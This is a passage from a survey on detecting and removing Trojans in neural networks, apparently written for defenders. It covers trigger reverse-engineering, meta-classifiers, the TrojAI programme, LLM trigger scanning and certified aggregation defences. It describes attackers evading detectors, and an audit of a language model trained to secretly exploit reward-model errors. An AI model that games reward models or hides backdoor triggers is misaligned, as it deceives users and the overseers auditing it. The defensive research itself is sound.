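It flags a label if the index is above 2 and the mask is smaller than the median. For example, suppose five labels have masks of size 100, 95, 110, 105 and 20. The median is 100 and the median distance from it is 5, so the label with the mask of size 20 has an index of about 10.8, and the label with the mask of size 110 has an index of about 1.3.

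Wang and colleagues tested this on six Trojaned networks. They made four with the BadNets method and took two face networks from Liu and colleagues, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark. All six had a label with an index above 3, and no label in the clean networks reached 2. The program always flagged the true target, but it also wrongly flagged 23 labels in a face network with 1,283 labels and one in the network with the square trigger.

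Wang and colleagues take an index above 3 to mean that a network is more than 99.7% likely to be infected, which is misleading. If the mask sizes of clean labels followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would be small enough for the program to flag. A clean network with 1,283 labels would then produce about 29 false alarms, but theirs produced none. The sizes evidently don't follow a normal distribution, so the index is better understood as a score with a threshold that worked on these networks.

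### Finding a trigger that the attacker didn't choose

The recovered triggers each worked on more than 97.5% of images, but some were very different from the attacker's. The table gives their sizes in pixels, counting partly covered pixels as fractions.

| Network | Attacker's trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
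| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| 2018 attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| 2018 attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the recovered trigger was in the right place and looked roughly like the original. In the two networks from the 2018 attack, it was in the wrong place and looked quite different. Wang and colleagues suggest that this attack makes a network respond to a wide range of triggers, and that their program finds the smallest one.

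The difference matters to a defender who wants to repair the network. In the network with the square trigger, Wang and colleagues switched off 30% of the neurons in a late layer, starting with those that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's square still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested only the recovered trigger would have thought the repair had mostly succeeded.

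Retraining the network to give correct answers despite the recovered trigger was much more effective, lowering the success rate of the attacker's square from 99.9% to 3.7%. However, retraining on clean images alone lowered it to 10.9%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on recovering a trigger.

### Large triggers, many targets and selected victims

Neural Cleanse works best when $D_{trig}$ contains all kinds of input, each with the same small patch and the same label. Wang and colleagues also tested cases where the attacker has a different objective.

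As the trigger gets larger, the mask for the target label grows until it looks like the masks for the other labels. On traffic signs, the detector missed the Trojan when the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for faces. The researchers explain that with more labels, it takes a larger change to turn every image into one clean label, so a larger trigger can still be detected.

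The program also had trouble when the attacker gave many labels their own triggers. Detection became very difficult when more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign labels were infected. The search still worked, and in the run the researchers plotted, every infected label had a smaller mask than any clean label. But small masks were now too common for the outlier rule to flag them. A defender who inspected the recovered triggers by eye could still have become suspicious.

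An attacker may also want the trigger to work only on certain inputs. Suppose a square turns 7s into 3s but has no effect on other digits. Turning every digit into a 3 still takes a large change, so the mask for 3 looks ordinary. The optimisation correctly finds a change that works on all inputs, but the attacker cares only about 7s.

A defender who doesn't know which inputs the attacker cares about can instead run the search separately for every pair of true label and target label. Wang and colleagues tried this on one Trojan in a digit network and found it. On the face network with 1,283 labels, their program took an average of 14.6 seconds to search each target label, or 5.2 hours in total. If each pair took as long, searching all 1.6 million pairs would take about 278 days. They suggest a way to divide up the search that would make it much faster, but they left a detailed evaluation for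 later.

### A more specific guess about the patch

The search in Neural Cleanse always returns some trigger, even for a clean label. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that many of the unwanted results were very large, scattered over the image, or on top of the object the network was supposed to recognise. It assumed that a real attacker would use a compact geometric shape or a common symbol in a corner, since a trigger in the middle could hide the object.

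They built this assumption into the search by adding penalties to the loss. One penalty makes large masks more expensive. Another penalises scattered masks by adding up the differences between neighbouring values:

$$s(m) = \sum_{i,j}(m_{i,j}-m_{i,j+1})^2 + \sum_{i,j}(m_{i,j}-m_{i+1,j})^2.$$

There are also two penalties that use the network's own answers:

$$\lambda_5\, L\big(F_{w'}(x \odot (1-m)),\, y\big) + \lambda_6\, L\big(F_{w'}(m \odot \Delta),\, y_t\big).$$

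The first of these terms is small if the network still gives the true label $y$ after the program blanks out the area under the mask, which means the trigger isn't covering anything important. The second is small if the trigger on an otherwise blank image produces the target label. Guo and colleagues also replaced the mask size in the outlier rule with a score that combines size, scatter and the results of tests like these.

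An F1 score measures how well the recovered trigger overlaps the real one. It combines the share of the recovered area that belongs to the real trigger with the share of the real trigger that was recovered, and a perfect match scores 1. For a white square of 8 by 8 pixels in the bottom right corner of a traffic sign, Neural Cleanse scored 0.58 and TABOR 0.97. Over all ten traffic-sign networks with white squares, Neural Cleanse averaged 0.52 and TABOR 0.77. With a more complicated trigger, the Firefox logo, Neural Cleanse averaged 0.37 and TABOR 0.50.

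The more specific guess therefore helped, but the researchers put all the triggers in this comparison in the corners, as their method assumes. They excluded watermarks, which Liu and colleagues had used in the 2018 attack. The comparison does not show how much accuracy the method loses when an attacker uses a different kind of trigger.

Guo and colleagues also count it as a false alarm when a patch happens to fool a clean network, because nobody planted that weakness. The Neural Cleanse team view such results more positively, because a label that is unusually easy to reach is a weakness the owner may want to know about. They disagree about what the detector is for. Someone checking whether a supplier is dishonest needs to separate planted triggers from natural ones, but someone who just wants a reliable network may want to fix both.

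### Triggers that change the whole image

Some triggers are colour filters, slight warpings of the picture, or patterns that differ for every image, rather than patches. A single mask and pattern can't describe them. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) proposed a detector called FeatureRE that looks for regularities inside the network instead.

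They reasoned that a trigger that works on any picture should affect some of the network's internal values in much the same way every time. They examined networks with six kinds of Trojan and found that, for most triggered images, the neurons most involved in the Trojan had similar values.

Their program splits the network into an early part $A$, which turns an image into internal values, and a later part $B$, which turns those values into an answer. It then looks for an image transformation $G$ and a mask $m$ over the internal values:

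$$\min_{G,\,m} L\big(B((1-m)\odot a + m \odot t),\, y_t\big), \qquad t = \operatorname{mean}\big(m \odot A(G(X))\big).$$

Here $a$ stands for the internal values of an ordinary image. The program replaces the values under the mask with $t$, the average of those values over the transformed images, and checks whether the network outputs $y_t$. Three limits keep the search from finding meaningless solutions. The transformed images must look similar to the originals, the values under the mask must vary little from one transformed image to the next, and the mask may cover only a small share of the internal values, 5% by default.

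The transformation $G$ is a neural network, so it can represent many more kinds of trigger than a patch can. The defender still makes a guess about the attacker's objective, but the guess is more about what the trigger does inside the network than how it looks.

Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with four other detectors that reconstruct triggers, including TABOR and ABS, the neuron-stimulating detector that Liu had helped to develop. For each kind of trigger, they trained 20 Trojaned and 20 clean networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of these networks that each detector classified correctly, where guessing would score 50.

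| Trigger | K-arm | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 98 |
| Image filter | 50 | 83 | 60 | 55 | 93 |
| Warping | 73 | 78 | 73 | 50 | 93 |
| Different pattern for each image | 55 | 58 | 55 | 50 | 95 |

K-arm, the best detector of patches, classified all 40 networks as clean, including the 20 with the filter trigger. TABOR flagged three of the 20 networks with the warping trigger and three of the 20 clean ones, so its verdict was unrelated to whether a network had a Trojan.

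With only 40 networks per row, one more mistake changes a score by 2.5 points, so the small differences in the first row mean little. The gap between patches and the other triggers is much too large to explain this way.

FeatureRE also depends on its assumption about the network's internal values being correct. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the method and designed the Trojan to violate that assumption, and the detector's accuracy fell to 65%. But this design made both terms of $O_A$ worse. The network's clean accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 94.3% for an ordinary patch Trojan, and the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to 93.7%. A detector can therefore be of some use even against an attacker who evades it, if evading it makes the Trojan less effective or the network less attractive to users.

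### Learning the guess from examples

In Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), Xu and colleagues train a second network, the meta-classifier, to learn the signs of a Trojan instead of specifying them by hand. The defender starts with a small set of clean data, 2% as large as the original training set in most experiments, and uses it to train 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 Trojaned ones. For each Trojaned network, the defender randomly chooses the trigger's position, size, colours and transparency, the target label, and the amount of poisoned data.

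The meta-classifier sees only how each network $F_i$ answers a few test inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_k$. Random inputs would reveal little about a Trojan, so the training adjusts the inputs and the meta-classifier's weights $\theta$ together:

$$\min_{\theta,\; x_1,\ldots,x_k} \; \sum_i L\big(M_\theta(F_i(x_1),\ldots,F_i(x_k)),\, b_i\big),$$

where $M_\theta$ is the meta-classifier and $b_i$ records whether the network has a Trojan. Ten inputs were enough. The preparation took about 14 hours for a digit task, but checking a new network then took less than three milliseconds. The defender doesn't need the weights of the network under test, only its answers with their probabilities.

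All of the example Trojans had a single target label. Xu and colleagues then tested the detector on Trojans with a different objective, where the trigger makes the network read each class as the next one, as Gu and colleagues had done with digits. They measured detection by the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen Trojaned network higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 50% for guessing.

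| Detector | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 51.5% | 52.3% |
| MNTD | 99.95% | 98.6% |

Neural Cleanse looks for one label that is easy to reach from all the others, and these networks have none. MNTD detected them even though its training examples didn't include this goal. It also detected Trojans inserted with the 2018 attack's method, scoring 99.99% on digits and 98.9% on CIFAR-10, while Neural Cleanse did no better than about chance. The signs its meta-classifier learned apparently don't depend much on the target label or on how the attacker inserted the Trojan.

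Xu and colleagues also tried to avoid guessing the attacker's objective by training a version of the meta-classifier only on clean networks and having it flag any network that looked different. For patch triggers, it scored 61.6% on digits and 64.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.8% and 92.0% for the version trained on example Trojans. For digits with a faint pattern blended over the whole image, it was no better than chance. It worked very well on data about electricity use, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. On images, at least, most of the success came from the examples, which reflect the defender's guess about the objective.

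The choice of examples also limits what the detector can find. Xu and colleagues' trigger formula covers patches and blended patterns, but not warping. When Wang, Mei and colleagues tested a detector of this kind on networks with a warping trigger, it classified 80% correctly, compared with 95% for FeatureRE. This is still much better than chance, so the failure was less severe than with the detectors that look for patches. Xu and colleagues recommend adding new kinds of Trojan to the examples, but a defender can only add the kinds they know about.

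Detectors can fail even when they assume the right objective. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse scored only 53.7% on CIFAR-10 networks with small patches and one target label, the case it was designed for.

Xu and colleagues also found that an attacker who knows all the details of MNTD can build Trojans that it always misses, with hardly any loss of clean accuracy or attack success. Their remedy resembles a mixed strategy. The defender sets the meta-classifier's weights at random and adjusts only the test inputs, so the attacker may know the procedure but not the resulting detector. Against attackers who prepared for this version, its score averaged 89% over nine tasks.

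### A programme of public tests

Researchers who test their own detector usually also choose the Trojans, and they may choose ones it is well suited to detect. The US intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), separated the two jobs in its TrojAI programme. According to IARPA, research teams developed detectors on specially designed datasets and saw their results on a public leaderboard. After each round, a separate group of testers analysed the submissions to find out when the detectors worked.

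The programme began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how the rounds moved from image classifiers to other systems. The 2021 rounds covered networks that classify the sentiment of a text, find names in it, or answer questions about it. The 2022 rounds covered object detectors and a network that detects malicious PDF files. Later rounds included agents trained by trial and error in simulated worlds and, in April 2024, large language models. In most rounds, a Trojan detector received a trained network and had to predict whether it contained a Trojan.

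Two approaches dominated the competition. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a network's weights without running the network on any input. It is fast and worked best on small networks when the defender had other networks for comparison. In large networks, the traces of a Trojan became too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, needs far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the networks grew.

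Weight analysis can still depend on a guess about the objective, even though it involves no candidate trigger. The defender needs some idea of how a Trojaned network's weights differ from a clean one's, and gets it from the networks used for comparison. If those contain only certain kinds of Trojan, the detector may learn to recognise only those kinds. Public rounds with known example networks create a similar risk, because detectors may be fitted to the organisers' choice of Trojans rather than the attacker's. The final report analyses detectors that fit the examples too closely.

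Reese and colleagues also report that techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and that teams had to do substantial work to adapt them even when the general idea stayed the same. A patch in the corner of a picture has no direct equivalent in a sentence. A program also can't change a word by a tiny amount to see whether that helps, as it can with a pixel's colour.

The testers also found natural Trojans, which are shortcuts a network learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball was one such trigger, but the programme covered many more kinds of model.

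### When the target can be any text

Neural Cleanse tries every target label. This is practical for 43 traffic signs, slow for thousands of faces, and infeasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token outputs, and the attacker may not care about the exact words.

The Trojan Detection Challenge is a public competition that used image classifiers in 2022. In 2023, its organisers removed this part of the problem. They gave participants a language model with many Trojans and told them the target outputs, so participants only had to find the triggers. In the formula for the attacker's payoff, they knew $t(x)$ and had to find $x_\Delta$.

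The organisers scored the submitted triggers on two criteria: whether they made the model produce the target text, and how closely they matched the triggers the organisers had planted. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report that participants found it much easier to do well on the first. On the second, the best methods scored only about 0.16 out of 1, roughly the same as random sentences similar to the known example triggers.

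Participants had therefore found inputs that produced the attacker's output, but most were not the inputs the attacker had chosen. The same thing happened with Neural Cleanse and the 2018 face networks. The problem is more serious for large language models, because they can produce almost any short text if someone searches hard enough for the right prompt. A defender who doesn't know the target output can't treat such a prompt as evidence of a Trojan.

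People can also investigate a model without assuming in advance what form its objective takes. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), mainly at Anthropic, tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to give answers these systems would rate highly, even when users wouldn't want them. Four teams then investigated it without knowing its hidden objective.

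Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke unusual behaviour, and examining the model's internal features. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, the experiment can't show how much each kind of access contributed.

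This was not a Trojan in the strict sense, because the behaviour didn't depend on a secret trigger. The teams could come across it in ordinary conversations, and the training data contained documents about the reward models' errors, which a supplier who planted a Trojan would be unlikely to hand over. The audit is evidence that people can identify an unfamiliar objective from good clues, but it is weaker evidence that they can find one an attacker has hidden behind a rare phrase.

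In the TrojAI final report, published in January 2026, Reese and colleagues write that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for language models, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The programme's success with trigger inversion on increasingly large networks therefore doesn't carry over to the largest models now in use. Reese and colleagues also regard completely removing a known Trojan as an unsolved problem for AI models in general.

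Soon afterwards, a Microsoft team described a more promising approach in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The team's scanner prompts a model to reveal memorised text and searches that text for possible triggers. It then checks whether each candidate produces changes the team had found in poisoned models when a trigger is present, such as unusual patterns in the attention heads, the parts of the model that relate words to one another. The scanner recovered working triggers from a range of models without being given the trigger or the target behaviour.

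A defender using the scanner no longer has to list the possible outputs, but does have to assume that the model has memorised its poisoned training data and that the trigger leaves recognisable traces. The scanner also needs the model's weights, which the provider of a commercial model may keep secret. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and has more difficulty reconstructing a trigger that makes the model write different insecure code each time.

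## How can a defender plan without knowing the objective?

A defender who can't find out the attacker's objective can either list the possible objectives and put probabilities or limits on them, or choose a defence that works for any objective. Probabilities are only useful if the list is complete and the numbers are roughly right. Defences that work for any objective don't require a list or probabilities, but so far they either greatly reduce accuracy or apply only to simple tasks.

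### Putting a probability on the objective

In 1967, the game theorist John Harsanyi introduced what are now called Bayesian games, in which a player may not know the other's payoffs. In the simple version that *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) describes, one player's type is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only that player learns the type. In a poisoning game, the type would be the attacker's objective, and the distribution would be the defender's prior, which is the probability they assign to each possible objective.

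A strategy for the attacker then specifies what each type would do. In a Bayesian equilibrium, no type of attacker can gain by acting differently, and the defender can't improve their average result over the types. According to *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021), Harsanyi proved that finite games of this kind have an equilibrium if the players share a prior and this is common knowledge.

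The invented company that can afford either a filter or a scan shows what a prior adds. With the filter, it loses 10 to accuracy poisoning and 60 to a Trojan. With the scan, it loses 30 and 10. Suppose the attacker wants a Trojan with probability $q$ and otherwise wants to lower accuracy. The company's average losses are

$$\text{filter: } 10 + 50q, \qquad \text{scan: } 30 - 20q.$$

They are equal at $q = 2/7$, so the company should filter if $q$ is lower and scan if it is higher. The table compares these choices with the minimax strategy, which filters with probability 2/7.

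| Probability of a Trojan attacker | Always filter | Always scan | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 28 | 24.3 |
| 2/7 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 20 | 24.3 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 12 | 24.3 |

A company that knows $q$ does worst when $q$ is 2/7, because for any other value either the filter or the scan would lose less than 24.3. Statisticians call this the least favourable prior. It is also the mix that an attacker would choose if they gained exactly what the company lost. That attacker would expect the company to respond with the better defence, and would therefore choose $q$ to make the smaller of the two losses as large as possible. One loss rises with $q$ and the other falls, so this happens where they are equal. In a zero-sum game, the highest average loss that the attacker can force is the same as the lowest that the defender can guarantee, which is why 24.3 is also the minimax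 loss. (The company's own probability of filtering is 2/7 too, but only because each defence loses 10 against the attack it suits.)

A wrong prior adds no loss if it still leads to the right choice. A company that believes $q$ is 0.4 will scan, which is still right if the true value is 0.9. If the prior leads to the wrong choice, the extra loss is $|70q - 20|$, where $q$ is the true probability. This can reach 50 for a company that filters and 20 for one that scans. Suppose the company puts $q$ at 0.1 and filters, expecting to lose 15. If $q$ is actually 0.9, it should expect to lose 55, compared with 24.3 under the minimax strategy.

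Rough limits on $q$ can be enough to plan with. If the company is sure that $q$ is at least 0.4, it should scan, and will lose at most 22 on average. But if it knows only that $q$ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, it can't guarantee an average loss below 24.3, because that range includes the least favourable prior.

These calculations also assume that $q$ stays the same whatever the company does. But an attacker who would be content with either kind of damage will choose a Trojan after learning that the company always filters.

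### Models with an attacker of unknown type

*Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) treats regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a label, as a Bayesian game between a learner and an adversary. Their goals conflict but need not be exact opposites, and the learner has a prior over the parameters of the adversary's goal. The paper identifies conditions under which the game has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium. If there were several, a learner who computed one could not be sure that the adversary would play the same one.

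In the version that Guo, Jordan and Lin study, the adversary changes the data that the model receives after training, from $X$ to $\bar{X}$, and tries to minimise

$$\sum_i c_i\, f(w, \bar{x}_i, z_i) + \Omega(X, \bar{X}).$$

Here $w$ is the model's weights, $z_i$ is the prediction the adversary wants for example $i$, and $f$ measures how far the model's prediction is from $z_i$. $\Omega$ is the penalty for changing the data. The learner knows all of these but not $c_i$, which is how much the adversary cares about example $i$. With a Trojan, this would be like knowing the target behaviour but not the intended victims.

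Großhans and colleagues' uniqueness condition was designed for quadratic costs. Guo, Jordan and Lin extended it to other smooth, convex costs, including the logistic loss often used for classification, and gave algorithms that provably converge to the equilibrium. A deep network's loss is not a convex function of its weights, so these results do not cover the networks that attackers usually Trojan.

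*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) extends Dritsoula and colleagues' detection game by giving the attacker one of $m$ types, over which the defender has a prior. Unlike in the earlier model, detection can also take away the attacker's reward. A type-$i$ attacker who uses pattern $v$ gains $g_i(v)$ if the defender misses it and loses $l_i(v)$ if the defender flags it. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, minus a penalty for false alarms. As in the earlier model, the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, so the equilibrium defence is a minimax strategy for the given prior.

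To find it, the defender needs to choose only one number per type, $G_i$, which is the most that a type-$i$ attacker can expect to gain. If the defender flags $v$ with probability $\pi$, the attacker expects $g_i(v) - \pi\,(g_i(v) + l_i(v))$. Keeping this at or below $G_i$ for every type, with as few false alarms as possible, requires

$$\pi(v) = \max\left\{0,\; \max_i \frac{g_i(v) - G_i}{g_i(v) + l_i(v)}\right\}.$$

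Suppose one type of attacker would gain 100 from a pattern and another would gain 60, and both would lose 20 if caught. To limit the first type's expected gain to 40, the defender must flag the pattern 50% of the time. To limit the second type's to 10, the defender must flag it 62.5% of the time. The defender uses the higher rate because it satisfies both limits.

The defender doesn't have to guess the prior if they have enough labelled examples of past attacks and ordinary behaviour. Roussillon and Loiseau show that the best $G_i$ can be estimated from these examples, and that the chance of missing the exact optimum falls exponentially as their number grows. But the defender still needs to know the payoffs of every type. A defender against Trojans has few past attacks to learn from, and may not have thought of the attacker's actual type.

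Their example with real data uses 284,807 credit card transactions and includes only one type of attacker, who wants as much money as possible. When blocking a legitimate payment cost 0.6% of its amount, the resulting strategy flagged payments of €700 about 90% of the time. When it cost 7.4%, the strategy flagged them about 10% of the time. The example shows how the cost of false alarms affects the defence, but it doesn't test what happens when the defender is unsure of the attacker's objective.

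### Planning without a shared prior

Harsanyi's equilibrium requires the attacker to know the defender's prior, which a real attacker seldom would. David Ríos Insua and co-authors developed adversarial risk analysis, which drops this requirement and gives advice only to the defender. The defender puts probabilities on what the attacker might value and believe, and works out the attacker's best move in each case. This gives a probability for every attack, and the defender chooses the defence with the best average result.

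For example, suppose the company thinks that accuracy poisoning is worth between 0 and 20 to the attacker and a Trojan between 0 and 10, whichever defence the company uses. If the two values are independent and every value in each range is equally likely, the Trojan is worth more with probability 0.25, so the company sets $q$ to 0.25 and filters. If it raises the top of the Trojan's range from 10 to 12, $q$ becomes 0.3 and the company should scan. The decision is sensitive to the guess, but a wrong decision near the threshold does little harm. At $q = 0.3$, the filter loses only 1 point more than the scan.

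Other models set limits on the unknown payoffs without assigning probabilities. Guo, Jordan and Lin cite 2006 work by Aghassi and Bertsimas on games where the players know only that the payoffs lie within a known set. Researchers have taken a similar approach to security games, in which a defender with too few guards to cover every target decides which ones to protect. The defender knows an interval for each of the attacker's payoffs and looks for the strategy with the smallest worst-case loss across those intervals.

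The earlier example of a defender who announces a mix of two filters shows what such limits are worth. The attacker paid a cost of 2 for placing poison far from the centre, so the defender could choose a mix that made nearby poison the attacker's better option. Now suppose the defender knows only that the cost is at least $c_{min}$. The probability of the wide filter then has to stay just below $(4 + c_{min})/12$, and the defender's loss is just above

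$$6 - \frac{c_{min}}{4}.$$

The loss is 5.5 if the cost is at least 2, 5.75 if it is at least 1, and 6 if it might be zero, which is the same loss as when both sides move at once. The upper end of the interval doesn't matter, because a higher cost only makes the attacker more willing to do what the defender wants.

### Training on separate parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how many poisoned samples can affect the answer, regardless of the attacker's objective. It splits the training data into $k$ parts, trains a separate network on each and combines their predictions by vote.

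The split must not let the attacker influence which part other people's samples go into. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each image to a part by adding up its own pixel values and taking the remainder after division by $k$. They also sort the images in each part and fix the random numbers used in training, so the same part always produces the same network. Adding or removing one sample then changes only one part, and so at most one vote.

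Suppose 240 networks look at a road sign, and 150 vote for "stop" and 90 for "speed limit". At worst, a poisoned sample turns one vote for "stop" into a vote for "speed limit", which reduces the lead by 2. After 30 such samples, the vote is tied at 120. If ties go to "stop", 30 samples can't change the answer. If they go to "speed limit", the limit is 29. In general, with $n_c$ votes for the winning label $c$, the number of changes that can't alter the answer is

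$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival label comes earlier in the list and therefore wins ties. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one sample and adding another.

The proof does not use $O_A$, so the guarantee is the same for every objective. A defender can apply it using only the votes of networks trained on data that may contain poison. If those votes are 150 to 90 and the attacker made no more than 29 changes, networks trained on the clean data would have given the same answer.

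The guarantee also covers inputs with a trigger, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool a cleanly trained model. If a sticker hides so much of a sign that clean networks misclassify it, the vote will preserve their mistake.

Levine and Feizi measured how many changes the method could tolerate for at least half of the test images, counting only images that it also classified correctly:

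| Data | Networks | Changes tolerated | Clean accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | – | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
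| German traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

With more networks, the attacker has to change more votes, but each network learns from less data. The digits are easy enough that the method still works with 20 training images per network. On CIFAR-10, each of 50 networks gets about 1,000 images, and accuracy is already poor. With 1,000 networks, the vote is right on less than half of the images, so there is no figure for half of them.

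These guarantees are too weak for the attacks described earlier. Turner and colleagues needed 75 poisoned images for their attack on CIFAR-10, but a vote among fifty networks can guarantee an answer against at most 25 changes, even if all the networks agree. The vote might well resist those 75 images in practice, but the proof doesn't cover that many.

The defense can tolerate many more changes if the attacker can change only labels. Each network can then learn from all the images without their labels, and needs labels only for its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 networks trained this way tolerated 392 changed training labels for half of the test images, with a clean accuracy of 89.0%. The defender still assumes nothing about the attacker's objective, but does assume that the training images are unchanged, which is false if the attacker pastes stickers onto them.

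### Newer guarantees

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, get a stronger defense from the same data by using each sample in several networks. They split the data into $kd$ smaller parts and give each part to $d$ of $kd$ networks. The defender knows which networks share a part. If some of them already vote for the runner-up, a poisoned sample in that part can't add those votes to the runner-up's total, so the attacker can do less damage in the worst case.

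They report that the original method could guarantee a correct answer for more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisoned samples, and for about 34% against 20. Their version raised the guaranteed share by up to 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 points on traffic signs. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the defender has to train $d$ times as many networks.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, question whether so many networks are necessary. The original proof assumes that changing one label is enough to change a network's vote. They instead calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change to change each network's vote. On CIFAR-10, 10 networks analysed this way tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels, in the median, than 1,000 networks under the original proof.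 Their main results are for a mathematical idealisation of very wide networks and cover only attacks on labels.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, include the trigger in the guarantee. The defender sets four limits: how many training examples the attacker can corrupt, how far the attacker can change each example's content, how far they can change its label, and how far they can change the input at test time. The defender then trains models on random samples of the data with added noise and averages their answers. The guarantee no longer depends on how a clean model would react to the trigger, as long as the trigger stays within the limit on test-time changes. These limits describe what the attacker can do, so the defender still doesn't have to guess the objective. Splitting the data and voting also works on networks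 of connected data, according to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), as long as each item is assigned to a part without relying on other items that the attacker could change.

Defences against poisoning may not have much room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean samples to get an input right, a training set of $N$ samples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. With 50,000 images and a learner that needs 1,000, the limit is on the order of 50. If the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Stronger guarantees would then have to come mainly from networks that learn from less data.

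These guarantees concern the training data. Someone who edits the finished weights, as Liu et al. and Hong et al. did, can change the vote of every network they edit. A user who has only the finished network can't use the method.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence for someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers. It is designed to work even against the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser helped construct in 2022. In the paper's example, a tax office buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The supplier could sell secret changes that make a fraudulent return pass, or build in a list of friends whose returns always pass. The defence should remove both kinds of backdoor without the tax office knowing about either.

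The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program for addition gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To compute $x + y$, a user picks a random number $u$ and has the program compute $x + u$, then $y - u$, and then the sum of the two results. With three calls, the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, it will almost certainly be right, even though the user never finds out which inputs cause errors.

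The same trick works on a model if the true labels follow a simple rule. Suppose the true label is $10 + 2x$, and an attacker has made the model output 0 at $x = 9$. The defender queries the model at two random points instead, say 3 and 5, and gets 16 and 20. The straight line through these outputs gives the correct label, 28, at $x = 9$. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so a few wrong outputs don't change the result.

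When the model has many input variables instead of one, the defender picks two random points that lie on a line with the point they care about. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues found a way to choose them so that each, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space. A model that is accurate almost everywhere will then usually answer both correctly, wherever the attacker has hidden the bad answers. The method needs no training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, $n$. However, extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$, the basic version requires the model to be within $\delta/(20n)$ at most points. With 100 variables, the model must be 2,000 times more precise than the guaranteed answer. A refined version reduces the magnification if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

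Another version produces an entire clean model. If every input is $+1$ or $-1$, any function of the inputs is a weighted sum of products of them:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} a_S \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

Suppose that every weight $a_S$ in the true function is either zero or at least $\tau$ in size, as holds for shallow decision trees with a suitable $\tau$. A model close enough to the true function on average must have a weight of at least $\tau/2$ in size wherever the true weight isn't zero. The defender can find the products with these large weights by querying the model. They then discard the model and estimate the weights from fresh labelled examples, so nothing the attacker chose remains in the result.

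The security proof assumes nothing about the attacker or the backdoor. It requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a small random sample. It also requires the true labels to be close to a function of the right kind and the inputs to follow a known distribution, which is uniform in these constructions.

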